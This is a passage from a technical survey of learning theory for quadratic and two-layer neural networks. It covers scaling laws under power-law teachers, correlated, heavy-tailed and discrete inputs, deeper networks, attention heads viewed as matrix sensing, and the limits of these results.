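
If the output weights fall off as a power law, the learner faces a trade-off like the one for quadratic targets with power-law eigenvalues. Nguyen and Barbier (2026), in *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks*, analysed teachers with v_i proportional to i^(−β), for activations without a second-order term. A neuron is learnable once

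(n/d)v_i²/(v + e)

exceeds a threshold that depends on the activation, where v without an index is the variance of the label noise and e the current test error. For β > ½, the number of learnable neurons therefore grows as (n/d)^(1/(2β)) until it reaches r, and the error is proportional to this number times d/n. These are the same exponents as for quadratic networks, with β in place of γ.

In the quadratic case, an eigenvector of the learned matrix starts to align with the true direction gradually as its eigenvalue emerges from the noise, whereas here the neurons' alignment jumps. In Nguyen and Barbier's equations, aligning a student neuron with overlap q carries an entropy penalty of about q²/2 when q is small, because fewer weight vectors have that overlap. If the activation has no second-order term, the gain in fit once the linear part is known starts at order q³. The penalty therefore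 exceeds the gain at small q, and the optimal overlap jumps from zero to a sizeable value. With a second-order term, the gain is also of order q², so the overlap can grow gradually from zero.

They trained students with Adam on a teacher with 100 tanh(2z) units, d = 200 and β = 1. With 40,000 samples, a student narrower than the teacher had a lower test error than one of full width, and for each sample size the error rose beyond a certain width. The error of a student with one unit per learnable neuron followed the predicted exponents, with a small gap that could come from the training procedure or from a real computational obstacle. The equations come from a heuristic argument that removes one neuron at a time. The Monte Carlo checks start with the learnable neurons already in place, so they test the predicted errors but not whether an algorithm can reach them.

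For activations with a second-order term there are theorems, though in a different regime. Defilippis, Krzakala and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal scaling laws in learning hierarchical multi-index models*, studied targets

a₁g₁(u₁·x) + … + a_rg_r(u_r·x),

with perpendicular directions u_k, coefficients a_k proportional to k^(−γ), and even functions g_k whose second Hermite coefficient is not zero. The number of directions r is fixed while d grows, and n is proportional to d. For γ > ½, they prove that the lowest possible error in estimating the directions falls as (d/n)^(1−1/(2γ)) until n is about r^(2γ)d, and as rd/n after that. Researchers had conjectured these rates for quadratic networks. The k-th direction becomes detectable at a number of samples proportional to k^(2γ)d.

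The method that achieves these rates is close to the first steps of gradient descent from small weights. One forms the matrix

Σᵢ T(y_i)x_ix_iᵀ,

where T is a bounded increasing function such as y/(1 + |y|), and keeps the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues stand apart from the rest. With T(y) = y this would be the matrix M(S*) of the earlier sections, up to a constant factor. The bounded function limits the influence of very large labels, which Li and colleagues achieved by discarding samples. In simulations with d = 2,000 and 10 directions, the error changed from the first rate to the second at about n = 100d, as predicted for γ = 1.

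The functions g_k don't have to be squares for this to work, because any even function with a second-order term makes the label correlate with (u_k·x)² − 1. A second training stage then learns the functions by projecting the inputs onto the directions found and fitting a wide layer of random units by ridge regression, using the other half of the data. Defilippis and colleagues prove that the final prediction error has the same rates, but leave open whether any other method could predict better.

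They also identify exceptions, such as the fourth Hermite polynomial, which has no second-order part although its square does. In that case, they expect the best efficient method to be an approximate message passing algorithm that achieves only half the rate exponent. The k-th direction then appears at about k^(4γ)d samples instead of k^(2γ)d. For γ = 1.25, ignoring constants, the tenth direction takes about 100,000d samples instead of 316d. They expect a learner with unlimited computing time to keep the original rates.

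The argument that higher orders act as noise no longer applies when r is fixed, because all the orders then depend on the same few projections of the input. Once the student has learned these directions, it only has to learn a function of r variables. *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit* (2025) proves that, for Gaussian inputs, a network with one hidden layer trained one layer at a time learns a broad class of such targets from about d samples, up to logarithmic factors. The proof requires training the hidden layer for more than a constant number of steps. When r is proportional to d, by contrast, identifying single neurons takes on the order of d² samples.

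### Correlated and heavy-tailed inputs

Suppose the inputs are Gaussian with covariance matrix C, so that x = C^(1/2)z for a standard normal z. Then

xᵀSx = zᵀ(C^(1/2)SC^(1/2))z,

and a quadratic network on correlated inputs performs ordinary matrix sensing of the matrix in brackets. If C is invertible, this matrix has the same rank as S and is PSD exactly when S is. With positive output weights and no bias, the uniqueness of S* from order rd samples therefore holds for correlated inputs too.

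Weight decay, however, still penalises the trace of S, not that of the matrix in brackets. To produce an output of a given size, a unit acting on a coordinate with input variance c needs a squared weight proportional to 1/c. If one coordinate has variance 4 and another ¼, the second needs a squared weight 16 times as large for the same output. Weight decay therefore biases solutions towards high-variance directions, and the exact thresholds for isotropic inputs no longer apply.

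Nobody has worked out the lowest possible error for correlated inputs when the activation has a second-order term, as it does in the quadratic network. The formulas for isotropic inputs depend on S* having no preferred directions, and C introduces some. For activations without a second-order term, Barbier and colleagues extend their theory to correlated inputs and find that the correlations lower the optimal error.

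They also tested this extension on MNIST images of handwritten digits, reduced to 12×12 pixels. This gives d = 144 and, with 60,000 images, a sample ratio of up to 2.9. The labels came from a random network with tanh(2z) activation. The lowest error matched the prediction for Gaussian inputs with the same covariance, except at small sample ratios. Barbier and colleagues suggest that a few very large eigenvalues of the image covariance may explain the mismatch. Because tanh has no second-order term, the experiment does not test the matrix-sensing part of the theory.

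Heavy-tailed inputs affect training more than they affect the identification of S*. Let x = cz, where c is a random scale that differs between samples. The condition for a student to fit sample i exactly, x_iᵀHx_i = 0, doesn't depend on the scale, so the number of noiseless samples needed to determine S* doesn't depend on the distribution of c. But the squared error on a sample is proportional to c⁴. If c is 10 for one sample in a thousand and 1 for the others, the rare samples account for about 91 per cent of the expected error, and gradient descent mostly fits them. Dividing each input by its length and each label by the squared length removes the problem.

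### Discrete inputs

Training on inputs whose coordinates are all +1 or −1 cannot determine the individual diagonal entries of S, but predictions on such inputs depend on those entries only through their sum. Sparse inputs cause a more serious problem. Suppose each input has exactly two ones and 98 zeros, as when it encodes a pair of items. The output for the pair (j, k) is S_jj + S_kk + 2S_jk, so each off-diagonal entry affects the output for only one of the 4,950 possible inputs.

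A teacher with a single unit whose weights are 1 on the first two coordinates and 0 elsewhere outputs 4 on the pair (1, 2). Changing the second weight to −1 changes this output to 0 and leaves the other 4,949 outputs as they were. A random half of all possible inputs has an even chance of omitting this pair, in which case both teachers fit the training data exactly, even though both matrices are PSD and have rank one. With random Gaussian inputs, a few hundred samples would be enough to identify the teacher.

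The damage to prediction is moderate in this example, since a student that picks the wrong teacher has an average squared error of 16/4,950, about 8 per cent of the average squared label. The paper that proves the theorem on targets with a fixed number of directions includes a conjecture that the theorem extends beyond Gaussian inputs, because a projection of many independent coordinates is approximately normal. That reasoning requires weights spread over many coordinates, and both the inputs and the teacher in the example break this condition.

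### Deeper networks

Suppose a second hidden layer also squares its weighted sums. Each unit j in that layer receives a weighted sum of first-layer outputs, which is xᵀS_jx for some matrix S_j, and the network's output is

(xᵀS₁x)² + (xᵀS₂x)² + …

This is a polynomial of degree four in x. With L layers of squares, the degree is 2^L. The output is still linear in a tensor, but for d = 100 and two layers this tensor has 4,421,275 free entries, compared with 5,050 for the matrix. The matrices S_j also share first-layer weight vectors, a constraint with no counterpart in matrix sensing. There is no equally convenient penalty, because computing the nuclear norm is NP-hard for tensors with three or more indices. The proof that wide students have no bad local minima uses convexity in S and does not carry over.

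In a deep network, a student can still learn some matrices separately. For two hidden layers and activations without a second-order term, Barbier and colleagues find that a student can partly learn the product of the two weight matrices without learning either factor, just as a student with quadratic activations learns WᵀW without learning W. With more data, the student also learns the individual neurons. When the output weights are normally distributed, it learns the first layer's neurons before the second's. If they are all equal, it learns the second layer and the product together, in one abrupt step.

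In simulations with equal output weights and n = 4d², Hamiltonian Monte Carlo stalled after recovering part of the first layer but none of the second, while Adam stalled at the higher error of a student that had recovered neither. For networks of up to five hidden layers, with activations that have no first- or second-order term, the theory predicts that the layers specialise at the same sample ratio and that deeper layers are always recovered less accurately. Deeper teachers also need more samples per layer.

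Wortsman Zurich, Tabanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws from Sequential Feature Recovery*, show that a step-by-step approach can avoid the full tensor problem for some targets. Their target is a high-degree polynomial composed of simpler features whose importance falls off as a power law. They apply a spectral method layer by layer and prove that it recovers the features one at a time, each once the number of samples passes that feature's threshold. Together, these steps make the test error fall as a smooth power law, faster than it does for shallow methods that do not adapt to the target.

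### Attention

The matrix form survives in a component of practical models. An attention head, the part of a language model that decides how strongly one word or token draws on another, computes a score for every pair of tokens. If the tokens have vectors x and z, and the head has weight matrices Q and K, the score is

(Qx)·(Kz) = xᵀQᵀKz = ⟨xzᵀ, QᵀK⟩.

Each score is therefore a rank-one measurement of QᵀK. For independent Gaussian tokens, the scores are the measurements uᵀXv of Cai and Zhang, without the trace term that complicates quadratic networks. The number of rows of Q and K limits the rank of QᵀK, as width does in a quadratic network. Weight decay on both matrices amounts to a nuclear-norm penalty on QᵀK, by the same argument that turned u² + w² into 2|uw| for two numbers. If Q = K, then QᵀK is PSD, and the score of a token with itself is the output of a quadratic network.

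A learner usually sees the scores only after a softmax, which turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to one. With two tokens, the first weight depends only on the difference between the two scores. This difference is linear in QᵀK, so the data are linear measurements passed through a known non-linear function. Adding the same number to both scores doesn't change the weights, so that shift can't be recovered from them, much as a trainable bias hides the trace in a quadratic network.

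Two 2025 papers build on this structure. *Single-Head Attention in High Dimensions*, by Boncoraglio, Erba and colleagues, develops a theory of generalisation, weight spectra and scaling laws for one head. *Bayes optimal learning of attention-indexed models* studies optimal learning of models based on attention. Defilippis and colleagues (2026) cite the single-head paper as one source of the conjectured rates they prove.

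### How far the conclusions carry

Barbier and colleagues argue that a theory in which n grows in proportion to the number of weights is closer to practice than one for extremely wide networks, because the most compute-efficient way to train large language models increases parameters and training tokens in equal proportion. They concede that language models are "far more intricate" than the networks they analyse. They also argue for going beyond quadratic networks, which they say can learn only a quadratic approximation of a general target and cannot recover the teacher's weights.

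For a random ReLU teacher, the second objection is weaker than it seems. The linear and matrix parts account for 97 per cent of a unit's variance, and when the output weights took few values, the student did not learn more than these parts in a reasonable time. But this percentage depends on the teacher. For tanh the matrix part is absent, so the quadratic model leaves out everything a student learns beyond a linear function.

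The exponents carry over to other activations better than the detailed mechanism does. For activations without a second-order term, Nguyen and Barbier find the same dependence on the number of samples that earlier work found for quadratic networks and other activations, and they suggest that it is universal. They also call the power-law assumption a simplification. It is motivated by power laws in natural images and word frequencies, which do not measure how important a network's features are, and it leaves out interactions between features.

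Defilippis and colleagues say their 2026 results are limited to two-layer networks with isotropic Gaussian inputs in the large-dimension limit, and they regard the model as a foundation for more realistic ones. Girardin and colleagues describe their use of approximate message passing outside its standard limit as a heuristic extension. *Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation* (2025) lists deeper networks, structured inputs and ordinary training on a mismatched target as natural next steps.

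Mismatched targets are the largest remaining gap between these models and practice. In nearly all the work above, the labels come from a network or a sum of simple functions with random weights. The experiment with handwritten digits also used labels from a random network, so its results do not cover digit recognition.
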